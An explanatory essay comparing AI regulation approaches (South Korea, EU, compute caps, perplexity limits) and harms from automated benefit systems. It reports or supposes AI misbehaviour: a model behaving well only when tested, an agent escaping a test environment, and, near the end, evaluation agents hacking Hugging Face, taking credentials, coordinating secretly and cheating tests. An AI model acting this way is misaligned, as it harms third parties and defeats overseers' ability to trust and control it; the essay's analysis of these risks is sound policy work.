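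CSET's English translation of the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* lists "high-impact" areas similar to those in the EU's Annex III. The list includes energy, drinking water, healthcare, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring, loans and decisions about public services. Some of its boundaries differ. For example, it covers student assessment from nursery to secondary school, so a system that marks university exams seems to be outside it, whereas the EU's list includes universities.

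A company offering high-impact AI must manage the risks, protect users, arrange human supervision, keep records and be able to explain the system's results as far as technically possible. If it is unsure whether its system counts as high-impact, it can ask the science ministry. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* notes that experts may advise the ministry but that the courts would settle any dispute. This process gives companies more certainty than the EU's self-assessed exemption.

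The act's rules for powerful AI start at 10^26 operations, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall below the threshold in South Korea but be presumed to have systemic risk in the EU. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) says that companies above the threshold may have to manage risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the ministry. Computing power alone may not trigger these duties. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the system must also use cutting-edge technology and be risky enough to significantly affect users' safety or fundamental rights.

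The two laws also categorise companies in the AI supply chain differently. South Korea's act covers businesses that develop AI and businesses that use someone else's AI to offer a product or service. A bank that offers customers an AI assistant would probably be in the second group. An organisation that only uses a finished tool in its own work, such as a hospital with the notes tool, is probably a "user" with no comparable duties. The EU would treat that hospital as a deployer, with duties if the tool is high-risk.

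South Korea's penalties are far smaller. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and a company that neglects its safety duties can be fined only if it then disobeys an order to correct the problem. The act applies to foreign developers whose systems affect Korean users or markets, but a fine of this size is unlikely to worry a company that spends billions on AI. Such a company probably cares more about its reputation and its relationship with the ministry.

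### How a rule for one company can make another do less

The arguments so far depend on which company knows about a risk and can control it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) adds an argument about incentives. In Fast Company Middle East, Laufer compares AI to food. If the law made restaurants inspect every ingredient but required nothing of their suppliers, the suppliers might check their goods less carefully.

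One mathematical model has two companies. A developer builds a general-purpose model and brings it to safety level b0. A specialist then adapts it into a product for a particular market and sets the product's safety level at b1, which can equal b0 but can't be lower.

Customers pay more for safer products, so the product earns revenue of r × b1. The developer receives a share d of this revenue and the specialist gets the rest. Each company pays for the safety it adds, and the cost grows with the square of the amount, so adding twice as much safety costs four times as much. The numbers c0 and c1 set how expensive safety is for each company. Their payoffs are:

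Developer: d·r·b1 − c0·b0²

Specialist: (1 − d)·r·b1 − c1·(b1 − b0)²

A regulator can set a minimum, or floor, for the developer's b0, the specialist's b1, or both. If either company walks away, both earn nothing.

The model comes from their paper, but the numbers here are illustrative. Let r = 1 and c0 = c1 = 0.5, and suppose the companies always split the revenue equally, so d = 0.5. The developer then earns 0.5·b1 − 0.5·b0², and the specialist earns 0.5·b1 − 0.5·(b1 − b0)².

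Without regulation, the specialist's choice is the easiest to work out first because it moves last. Each additional unit of safety always brings it 0.5 in revenue and costs it an amount equal to the safety it has already added, b1 − b0. It therefore adds safety until that cost reaches 0.5, which gives b1 = b0 + 0.5.

The developer can predict this, so it knows that each unit of safety it contributes will raise the final level by one unit and bring it 0.5 in revenue. One more unit costs b0, so the developer stops at b0 = 0.5, and the specialist raises the safety level to 1.0. Each company receives 0.5 in revenue and spends 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.125, so each makes a profit of 0.375.

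Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach at least 0.9, which is below the 1.0 it already reaches. If the developer does nothing, the specialist must now provide all 0.9 itself. That costs 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.405 and brings in 0.45, leaving a profit of 0.045. The specialist accepts, because this is still better than walking away.

The developer receives 0.45 without spending anything, more than the 0.375 it earned before. If it invested a b0 below 0.4, the specialist would still stop at 0.9, so the developer would pay for safety without gaining any revenue. Above 0.4, the specialist would go back to adding 0.5, and the developer could earn at most 0.375. The developer therefore invests nothing, and the rule reduces the product's safety from 1.0 to 0.9.

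Suppose instead that the regulator sets a floor of 0.6 for the developer and 1.2 for the finished product. The developer contributes exactly 0.6. Raising its contribution to 0.7 would only reduce the specialist's work, and beyond 0.7 each extra unit would cost the developer more than the 0.5 it brings in. The specialist would prefer to stop when the product reaches 1.1, but it has to reach 1.2, so it also adds 0.6. Each company receives 0.6 in revenue, spends 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.18 and earns 0.42. The product is safer, and both companies earn more than they did without regulation.

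The developer and the specialist could not have achieved this with a promise alone. If the developer had already contributed 0.6, the specialist would earn 0.425 by adding only 0.5, slightly more than the 0.42 it would earn by keeping its promise. The developer would then earn 0.37, less than the 0.375 it could earn by ignoring the deal, so it would never make the extra investment. The two floors make the promise binding. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

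The same formulas give the results of two other rules:

| Rule | Developer's safety, b0 | Final safety, b1 | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Specialist must reach 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.045 |
| Specialist must reach 1.2 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.355 | 0.475 |
| Developer must reach 0.6 and specialist 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

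Three of these rules produce a safety level of 1.2: the rule that binds both companies, a strict rule for the specialist alone, and a strict rule for the developer alone. In this example, then, the case for binding both is that only this rule leaves both companies better off, not that it makes the product safer than any other rule could. The strict rule for the specialist takes all the specialist's profit, which in reality might drive it out of the market. The strict rule for the developer leaves the developer slightly worse off than no regulation.

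### When a rule backfires

In this example, a floor for the specialist alone reduces safety if it is above 0.75 and below 1.0. The developer earns half the floor if it invests nothing and 0.375 if it carries on as before, so it prefers to invest nothing only when the floor is above 0.75. If the floor is 1.0 or higher, safety can't fall below what the companies would have provided without it.

Laufer and colleagues prove that such a range exists whenever costs grow in this way and the two companies share the revenue. In their fuller version, the companies also choose how well the product performs. Some weak rules for the specialist then provably backfire whenever the market would lead each company to invest in both safety and performance. If customers paid nothing for safety and the companies provided none, no rule could make matters worse.

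In the model, a rule that binds only the developer never backfires, which supports developer duties. But binding both companies does not always prevent the problem. If the floors in the example were 0.1 for the developer and 0.9 for the product, the developer would contribute only 0.1, earn 0.445 and leave the product at 0.9. It would go back to contributing 0.5 only if its own floor were at least about 0.39. A government that gives developers only token duties and relies on product makers for the rest could therefore still reduce safety.

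The result also depends on how the companies divide the revenue. A developer with a share of 0.1 would invest 0.1 without regulation, so it would save little by stopping. Only floors between 0.95 and 1.0 would then backfire. With a share of 0.8, the range would start at about 0.61.

The companies might renegotiate their shares once they knew the rule. Laufer and colleagues tested this in 49,686 simulated games with three kinds of bargain, and some rules backfired under all three. The bargains maximised the companies' total profit, the product of their profits, or the profit of whichever company earned less.

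Bargaining can still stop a particular rule from backfiring. With the floor of 0.9 in the example, a bargain that maximised the lower of the two companies' profits would cut the developer's share to 0.275. Each company would earn about 0.25, and safety would still fall to 0.9. A bargain that maximised the product of their profits would cut the developer's share to about 0.2, low enough for it to keep investing, and safety would stay at 1.0. But a floor of 0.98 would backfire even under that bargain.

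### What the model leaves out

The model treats safety as a single number, so the specialist can make up for anything the developer fails to do if it spends enough. This is plausible for work either company can do, such as filtering harmful outputs, but much less plausible for a hidden tendency to deceive, which the specialist can't detect or remove. The argument that each company controls different risks and the argument about backfiring therefore apply to different faults. If the specialist could not meet its legal standard without the developer's help, it would refuse to buy an unsafe AI model, so the developer would still have a reason to invest in safety.

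The model also has only one developer and one specialist. In reality, a software company unhappy with a careless developer might switch to a rival, which could discourage developers from cutting back. Laufer and colleagues leave the effects of competition to future research. The model leaves out deployers such as hospitals and banks, so its results don't apply directly to duties on them. Its regulator can measure safety exactly and catch every violation, which no AI regulator can do.

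The paper's main limitation is that it has no data on real companies. It shows that a weak rule could make products less safe, but not that any rule has done so, how large the effect would be, or whether a given law is weak enough to cause it. To find out whether the EU's high-risk duties are that weak, a researcher would need to know how safe hiring tools would be without them. The two years in which the EU regulates models but not most high-risk systems might provide a baseline, if anyone measures how safe those systems are before the duties begin.

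## The case for limiting powerful systems first

Risk tiers, developer duties and laws that combine them mostly let a company go ahead with something dangerous if it manages the risk. That works only if somebody can tell whether the company has succeeded. Supporters of the limits-first argument think that nobody can do this for the most powerful systems, and they reason roughly like this:

1. To assure the public that an AI system is safe and respects people's rights, someone must be able to test the system, correct it, and hold it and its owner to account.
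2. Above some level of capability or private power, nobody can yet do all of this.
3. Above that level, a duty to manage risk therefore cannot provide assurance, however carefully a company carries it out.
4. Governments should therefore limit these systems first, and allow them only once somebody can provide the assurance.

Suppose a developer covered by SB 53 trains a model that can recognise tests and behaves well only during them. The developer follows its safety framework, runs every test it promised and publishes an accurate summary. It has complied with the law, but nobody has learned how the model will behave in ordinary use. Researchers disagree about how close today's models are to doing this, so step 2 is a factual claim that could be wrong.

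Some people who favor limiting powerful systems first fear losing control of AI. Others fear what companies and governments can do to people with AI, even when the systems work as their owners intend.

### Losing control of the system

The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes the most detailed case about control in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Aguirre, who helped found the Future of Life Institute, thinks AI companies are close to building systems that are highly autonomous, broadly capable and at least as intelligent as the best humans. Such a system's behaviour comes from training rather than from code written line by line, and engineers can't reliably predict what the system will do to reach a goal. Aguirre asks how we can "control something that we can neither understand nor predict".

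People can control some things they don't fully understand. Anaesthetists safely use drugs whose workings are still partly unknown, because they can watch the patient and stop the drug. Aguirre's argument therefore depends more on whether people could stop a system than on whether they understand it. He expects that they couldn't stop one that worked much faster than they did and kept improving itself. He still supports building what he calls Tool AI, which can be very powerful as long as it doesn't combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

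Aguirre's institute, the Future of Life Institute, also published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it will be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. Even a system that everyone believed to be safe would need that public support. The AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that they wanted a global ban, unlike the temporary pause that campaigners requested in 2023. The one-sentence statement doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree.

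The campaign group PauseAI thinks that rules protect people better the earlier they apply. Its *4 Levels of AI safety regulation* sorts rules by whether they apply to a model's use, its release, its training, or the chips and algorithms behind it. A rule about use depends on millions of users obeying it, and a ban on release does not help if a dangerous model leaks from the laboratory. PauseAI therefore wants developers to prove that certain models are safe before training them, and suggests licences and a ceiling on training compute. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, adds that a developer may learn that a model is dangerous only after training it, when thieves can already steal it.

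### Power over people

In early 2021, a few months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, the digital rights organisation Access Now published *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks*. The paper calls rights "non-negotiable" and objects that a risk-based law would have companies weigh their own operational risks against other people's rights. Companies that want to sell a product also have a reason to play down its dangers.

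If the maker of a face-recognition system that watches a city square cuts its error rate from 1% to 0.1%, a risk assessment will probably record an improvement. But the police can now follow everyone in the square more reliably, which was the original objection to the system. Access Now argues that no safeguard can fix uses like this, so governments should ban them.

For all other uses of AI, Access Now wanted whoever develops or deploys a system to complete a compulsory impact assessment showing that it does not violate human rights. This duty would apply regardless of risk category, so that a dangerous system wrongly labelled low-risk would not escape scrutiny. When companies complained that the EU might put too many systems in the high-risk tier, Access Now replied that the purpose of identifying risks was to protect rights, not to limit the number of high-risk systems.

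Other groups applied the same reasoning to migration. In an open letter, EDRi (2021), a network of European digital rights groups, asked for a ban or moratorium on automated technologies at borders until independent assessors had checked them. Like step 4, this would limit the technologies now and permit them later if the assessment goes well.

These groups were less hostile to risk categories than the slogan "rights, not risks" suggests. After the Commission published its proposal, Access Now's *Submission to the European Commission's Consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) called it a workable framework that needed significant changes. A later statement by 115 organisations, described in AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first*, asked for a more flexible approach to risk. Much of the dispute was then about how many uses belonged in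 the top tier. The Act banned several of these uses, with exceptions for the police.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group, is more concerned with corporate power. It argues that a few technology companies control so much of the data, computing power and market for AI that rules about individual products do not address the main problem. It favours remedies such as antitrust enforcement.

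A limits-first law could use any of the triggers in existing laws. The bans that Access Now wants depend on how people use AI, a ceiling on training depends on the model, and antitrust remedies depend on the company. A limits-first law would differ in substance, because it would forbid some things until someone could provide assurance, instead of permitting them under supervision.

### Caps on computing power

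Aguirre proposes two limits on AI computation in the chapter *How to not build AGI*. "AGI" usually stands for artificial general intelligence, but he also uses the letters for autonomy, generality and intelligence. Governments would forbid any AI output that took more than 10^27 operations in total to produce. They would also forbid systems from running faster than 10^20 operations a second, roughly the combined speed of 100,000 chips that each perform a thousand trillion operations a second. The first limit is meant to restrict how capable a system can become, and the second is meant to restrict how far it can outpace the people overseeing it.

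He would enforce the caps partly through the chips. Many phones already have hardware that blocks unapproved software. A similar feature in an AI chip could make it work only in a known location, connect only to approved chips, or stop after a licensed amount of computation until someone renewed the licence. Only a few companies make these chips, so governments would not have to inspect everyone's computers.

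In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a much stricter treaty led by the United States and China. The institute has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those that use between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

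| Training compute, in operations | What starts there |
|---|---|
| 10^22 | Approval and monitoring under the treaty of Scher and colleagues |
| 10^24 | The treaty's ban |
| 10^25 | Reporting under Aguirre's plan; presumed systemic risk under the EU's AI Act |
| 10^26 | The laws in California, New York and Illinois; South Korea's threshold |
| 10^27 | The cap in Aguirre's plan |

Aguirre's cap is 1,000 times higher than the treaty's. The treaty would have stopped the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, while Aguirre's cap would allow a training run 250 times larger. The caps differ partly because they have different purposes. Aguirre's is meant to prevent runaway superintelligence, and he relies on liability and licences for systems below the cap. Scher and colleagues want to stop before AI can automate AI research, and they chose a low cap because nobody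 knows how much training that takes.

Aguirre thinks the relevant chips already have the features needed for a first version of his plan, but Scher and colleagues think inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to chips, because methods of checking them remotely are immature. Their caution seems wiser for a treaty between countries that distrust each other.

Any fixed cap also weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take about 10^22 in a little over four years and would no longer need approval. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on better general-purpose algorithms, and check compliance partly by interviewing researchers. They admit that restricting research is normally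 a bad idea. Aguirre accepts that his caps might have to fall over time and could become irrelevant if computing power stopped mattering much.

### Grading systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence

Below the caps, Aguirre would grade AI by how far it combines autonomy, generality and capability. A tool that summarises doctors' notes does one job and doesn't act on its own, so it would face light regulation. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and existing vehicle rules would continue to cover it. A personal assistant that runs many kinds of errands is both general and autonomous, but it would avoid the strictest rules if it were not very capable.

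A system that scored highly on all three would expose its makers to strict liability. An injured person would not have to prove carelessness, and could recover the full amount from any of the companies responsible. Executives might face criminal charges in some cases, and a judge could order a company to stop training. A developer could avoid strict liability by making a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system was weak, narrow, passive or controllable enough.

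Aguirre would later add licences. Developers of weaker systems would only have to notify the regulator, while developers of the most powerful systems would have to give numerical guarantees of safety before starting development. These risk tiers are based on what a system can do instead of what people use it for. They would have some of the same boundary problems as the EU's list of uses. For example, a customer can connect a passive chatbot to email, a bank account and a program that keeps prompting it to continue, and the chatbot's developer may not know that it has become autonomous.

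### OpenAI's evolving limits

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down together. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence could become relative to people, in an essay called *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

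This resembles step 4, but Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The education researcher Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of "saying there are no limits" in his commentary on the essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. That is a fair description of the proposal so far, since a limit without a number can't stop anyone. OpenAI does say it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment. It also says it lost ground to competitors because of the pause, and uses this to argue for shared rules.

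OpenAI suggests perplexity as the metric. It measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower scores are better. For example, a model that gives "penicillin" a 50% chance of following "the patient is allergic to" does better on that word than one that gives it 10%. A perplexity of 2 over a whole text means that the model's predictions were, on average, about as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely words.

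In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from training ever better predictors of this kind. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores even though they help its competitors. Each score is a loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. OpenAI measured the scores on its internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026).

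GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, where lower is better, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these scores are natural logarithms averaged over each word or piece of a word, the typical probability a model gave the right answer rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% at 0.76, and would be about 50% at 0.70. Small changes in the score have accompanied large changes in ability, so regulators would need to measure it precisely. Companies would also need to test on a shared text, which can't be OpenAI's private code.

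### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with the company's own scores and an offer to work on shared measures. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit.

Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns later through reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's response to a proposed AI speed limit, says that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

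Kaplan also thinks companies could cheat by training a model in ways that worsen its score without making it less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a comic example, a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly, since it does contain the letter, and still be able to write dangerous software.

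His third worry is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to teach models unintended aims. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments in this stage of training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track how capable finished models are, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

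The two companies' positions are closer than they appear in this exchange. Pachocki had proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining. Larsen and colleagues, who want AI development to slow down urgently, think a perplexity limit would be good but weaker than other proposals.

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would cap the computing power a company uses to make AI more capable. The cap would cover reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, and leave computing power free for safety research. Because a company would have a reason to relabel capability work as safety work, Westover and Sheffield would rather count too much as capability work than too little. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development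 inside frontier labs* already reports how the company divides its computing power, how much of its research AI performs, and how well people oversee its agents. Outsiders would have to check such figures before a government could rely on them, and Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators do so.

### Whether limits have to come first

If steps 1 to 3 are true, duties to manage risk are not enough for the most powerful systems, which is a good reason to add limits. That does not mean the limits must come before the duties, because a legislature could pass a cap, an audit requirement and a reporting rule on the same day.

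The case for limiting powerful systems first depends on two further claims, both made by Scher and colleagues: that the harm would be irreversible, and that nobody could tell in time that a dangerous level was close. They argue that AI researchers can't reliably predict when a model will develop a dangerous ability. Once such a model existed, governments would have to control every use of it as well as the training of new ones, which would require much more intrusive surveillance. Waiting would also let AI chips spread to more places, some of them secret.

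They add that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and that no government would accept such odds from a nuclear power station. Unlike a reactor's failure rate, the 10% is an opinion rather than a measurement, and experts' estimates vary widely. But even a much smaller chance would justify a lot of caution. It is harder to weigh the risk against the harm a ban could do, because a halt lasting decades might delay treatments for people who are ill now. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up some benefits of AI, though it would allow existing models and specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

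Even if both claims are right, limits have priority only for systems near the dangerous level. Employers and job applicants gain nothing if the EU delays its rules on CV-ranking tools until the world has agreed on a cap. Aguirre himself separates the AI that governments must prohibit from the AI they must manage, and says they can start on oversight and liability immediately. He considers the limit more important, but some of the duties in his plan would probably take effect before it.

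Imposing limits first is easier to defend for the border systems in EDRi's letter. A government that has not yet bought a system for analysing asylum seekers' voices can wait for an independent assessment. It loses little by waiting and needs no treaty to do so.

### Whether a burden of proof would do instead

Governments could also require companies to prove that a system is safe before they build it. If nobody can yet prove this for the most powerful systems, the rule would in effect ban them. In principle, this burden of proof looks better than a fixed cap, because it would allow a powerful system that a developer had proved safe, whereas a cap would block it.

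A burden of proof is difficult to apply because someone has to judge the proof. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 3 × 10^27 operations. An official applying Aguirre's cap would compare that number with the limit and refuse, whereas an official judging a safety case would have to assess hundreds of pages from people who know far more about the model and want permission to build it. Larsen and colleagues similarly say that a perplexity limit, for all its faults, is harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case. A cap will block some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones, but a company can't get past it with a persuasive argument. Aguirre wants both a cap and safety cases for systems below it.

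*Narrow Rules are not Enough* (2022), by Ondrej Bajgar and Jan Horenovsky on the legal website Verfassungsblog, proposes another alternative. Producers of autonomous AI would have a legal duty to prevent violations of negative human rights, meaning people's rights not to suffer certain harms. Developers would train a system to predict whether a court-like body would find that a planned action violated those rights, and to refrain if so. Unlike a list of banned uses, the duty would cover harms that no legislator had foreseen. But somebody would still have to check that a powerful system had learned to refrain, and according to step 2, nobody can. Liability would also come only after the harm, so the proposal suits failures that a court can still put right.

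### Who would hold the power

Jeremy Howard, who objects to holding toolmakers liable for misuse, argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that limits on development could create the concentration of power that critics of AI companies fear. He points out that a company with full access to a model can do much more with it than customers who use a restricted service. If the law let only a few licensed companies have that access, they could become more powerful than governments. Everyone else would have a strong motive to steal the models, and the licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world.

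This objection is serious for licences but weaker for a cap that applies to everyone. If nobody may train a model above 10^27 operations, no company has one that its rivals are forbidden to build. The cap would still favour companies already close to it. Governments might also exempt their own armed forces, and Howard's warning would then apply fully.

Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it might leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. They concede that governments could abuse the treaty's powers to monitor chips and track researchers, and suggest keeping those powers narrow and sharing them between countries. This may not reassure people who distrust governments as much as companies.

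Howard also doubted that anyone could enforce a cap, because volunteers could pool their gaming computers over the internet to train a model. When he wrote, the world had more computing power in gaming machines than in AI data centres. That has probably changed, and training over home connections is slow, but better algorithms would make pooling more useful. He would regulate high-risk uses, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and strengthen that infrastructure.

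### Strengthening society instead

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take that last idea further in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They want governments to reform institutions and build society's resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI's risks. A hospital that can work offline for a week, for instance, is safer whether a criminal, a foreign state or an AI system attacks its network.

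Scher and colleagues agree that resilience is worthwhile but think it is not enough. They say attack may take far fewer resources than defence in some fields, possibly including biological weapons. Even where defenders eventually win, as they might in cybersecurity, a dangerous period could pass before they repair every important system.

The two sides disagree mainly about speed. If a very capable system needs years to gain influence, because companies adopt it slowly and people keep checking its work, then regulators have time to test it, correct it and punish careless owners, and step 2 is too pessimistic. If it can gain influence in weeks by acting through computers, institutions will not adapt in time. The case for a cap depends on which side is right, but the case for funding resilience doesn't, because resilience is useful either way.

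### Rivals who keep going

A country that limits its own developers may fall behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the limit elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

They conclude that the limit must be global. The two countries would verify each other's compliance through inspections, intelligence and whistleblowers, and would press others to join by offering security and access to AI for permitted uses, and by imposing sanctions if necessary. The proposed treaty would allow countries to escalate to other means of disrupting the project if a state tried to build superintelligence anyway. It doesn't specify those means, but a government reading it would surely think of sabotage or military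 force.

A national cap could still give a country a few more months, which it might use to improve its defences. But it could not achieve the protection that limits are meant to provide, because a dangerous system built abroad would threaten people at home too. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist. The objection about rivals is much weaker against bans on uses, since the EU can keep emotion recognition out of its own workplaces whatever other countries do.

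### Whether weak rules help or delay strong ones

People who want a ban on superintelligence disagree about whether to support milder laws such as SB 53. Incident reports and protected whistleblowers might reveal something alarming enough to persuade politicians to act, and officials who have supervised developers for a few years will be better at enforcing a limit. But campaigners have limited time, and legislators who have passed one AI law may feel they have dealt with the problem. Psychologists have found mixed evidence on whether agreeing to a small request makes people more willing to agree to a large one.

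The American laws give some evidence for each side. SB 53 may have held back stricter bills, as CSIS thinks, but Illinois went further within a year and the Senate draft would go further still. Neither the Illinois measure nor the Senate draft comes close to banning training.

Scher and colleagues would start with transparency and measures to build confidence between countries, then work up to the full treaty. What a weak law requires probably matters more than how weak it is. *Keep the Future Human* proposes that developers first report the computing power they use to train and run their largest models, because a government cannot enforce a cap on something it has not measured. Requiring these reports does much more to prepare for a cap than only requiring a company to publish a safety plan.

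## Whether harm arises in use or in development

Defenders of risk tiers and supporters of developer duties disagree first about when harm begins. Risk tiers impose duties at the right stage if harm begins when somebody uses AI to make a decision. But if it begins while a company is training or testing a model, rules that start at the point of sale come too late to prevent it.

A harm can arise from both development and use. A hiring tool may pick up a bias in training but hurt nobody until an employer uses it. For a legislator, the stage at which somebody could have prevented the harm matters most.

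### Benefit debts in the Netherlands and Australia

In the 2010s the Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefit, used a model that scored applications for risk and sent the highest-scoring ones to officials for checking. The score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch national. According to Amnesty International, the officials were not told why the model had flagged an application. When the authority found a fault, it often demanded the whole benefit back, so a parent who could not document a few hundred euros of their own contribution might owe tens of thousands.

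By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. In its 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as tax officials. The cabinet resigned the following month. The Dutch data protection authority found that the use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

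The model caused only part of this. Officials also singled out families because of the childcare agency they used, and the demands for full repayment came from a harsh reading of the law that the highest administrative court upheld until 2019. If there had been no model, officials might have checked fewer parents without Dutch nationality, but the parents they did check would have faced the same ruinous bills.

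Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was simpler still. It compared the fortnightly income that people on benefits had reported with the yearly income in their tax records. If the two didn't match, it could spread the yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and treat the average as the person's actual income for each fortnight.

Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claimed benefits for the other half and truthfully reported no income. That A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. The scheme would treat the student as having hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, and the student would have to prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from years before.

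In 2021 Australia's Federal Court estimated that the scheme had affected about 433,000 people and produced about A$1.76 billion in invalid debts, of which the government had collected about A$751 million. In July 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned before the launch that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. It also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after being pursued for debts under the scheme.

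No law on frontier developers would have covered either system. A cap on computing power would not have protected these families either, because Robodebt's arithmetic was simple enough to do on a phone. The rights-based version of the limits-first argument addresses these cases better, because Access Now wanted every system, however simple, to be assessed for its effect on human rights.

The AI Act's risk tiers would have covered the Dutch model, because the Act lists systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits as high-risk. The provider would have to look for bias, and the authority would have to assess the effect on fundamental rights. That assessment becomes compulsory in December 2027. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template for it until 15 January.

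The EU AI Act's risk tiers would probably not have covered Australia's Robodebt scheme. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce an output, and its recitals exclude programs that only carry out rules written by people. Robodebt applied a rule of that kind when it divided annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly income. The royal commission into the scheme recommended a legal framework for automation in government generally and a body to audit it, which would cover spreadsheets as well as neural networks.

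Both governments were also breaking existing laws. Opponents of new AI rules could fairly cite this as evidence that existing law is enough, but those laws took years to help anyone. A compulsory assessment before launch might have exposed the problem sooner, though it would not necessarily have stopped Robodebt, because officials went ahead despite the legal warning.

### Tests that reached other companies' systems

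The cases from 2026 began inside AI companies. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the July break-in at Hugging Face to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. During tests of their hacking ability, agents running on OpenAI's models got onto the internet, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had already released, copied private test data into a public dataset.

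The agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the episode did not affect its customers' data or its services. OpenAI (2026) updated its first disclosure on 28 July to add that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They were looking for answers to the test, which had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Agents that were supposed to work separately shared their findings and divided up the work. Some agents declined to take part because they judged the hacking unethical.

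OpenAI traced some of this behaviour to training. Attempts to cheat by probing the test environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and the training then reinforced them. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased. This strongly supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's claim that dangerous tendencies can form where no customer could detect them.

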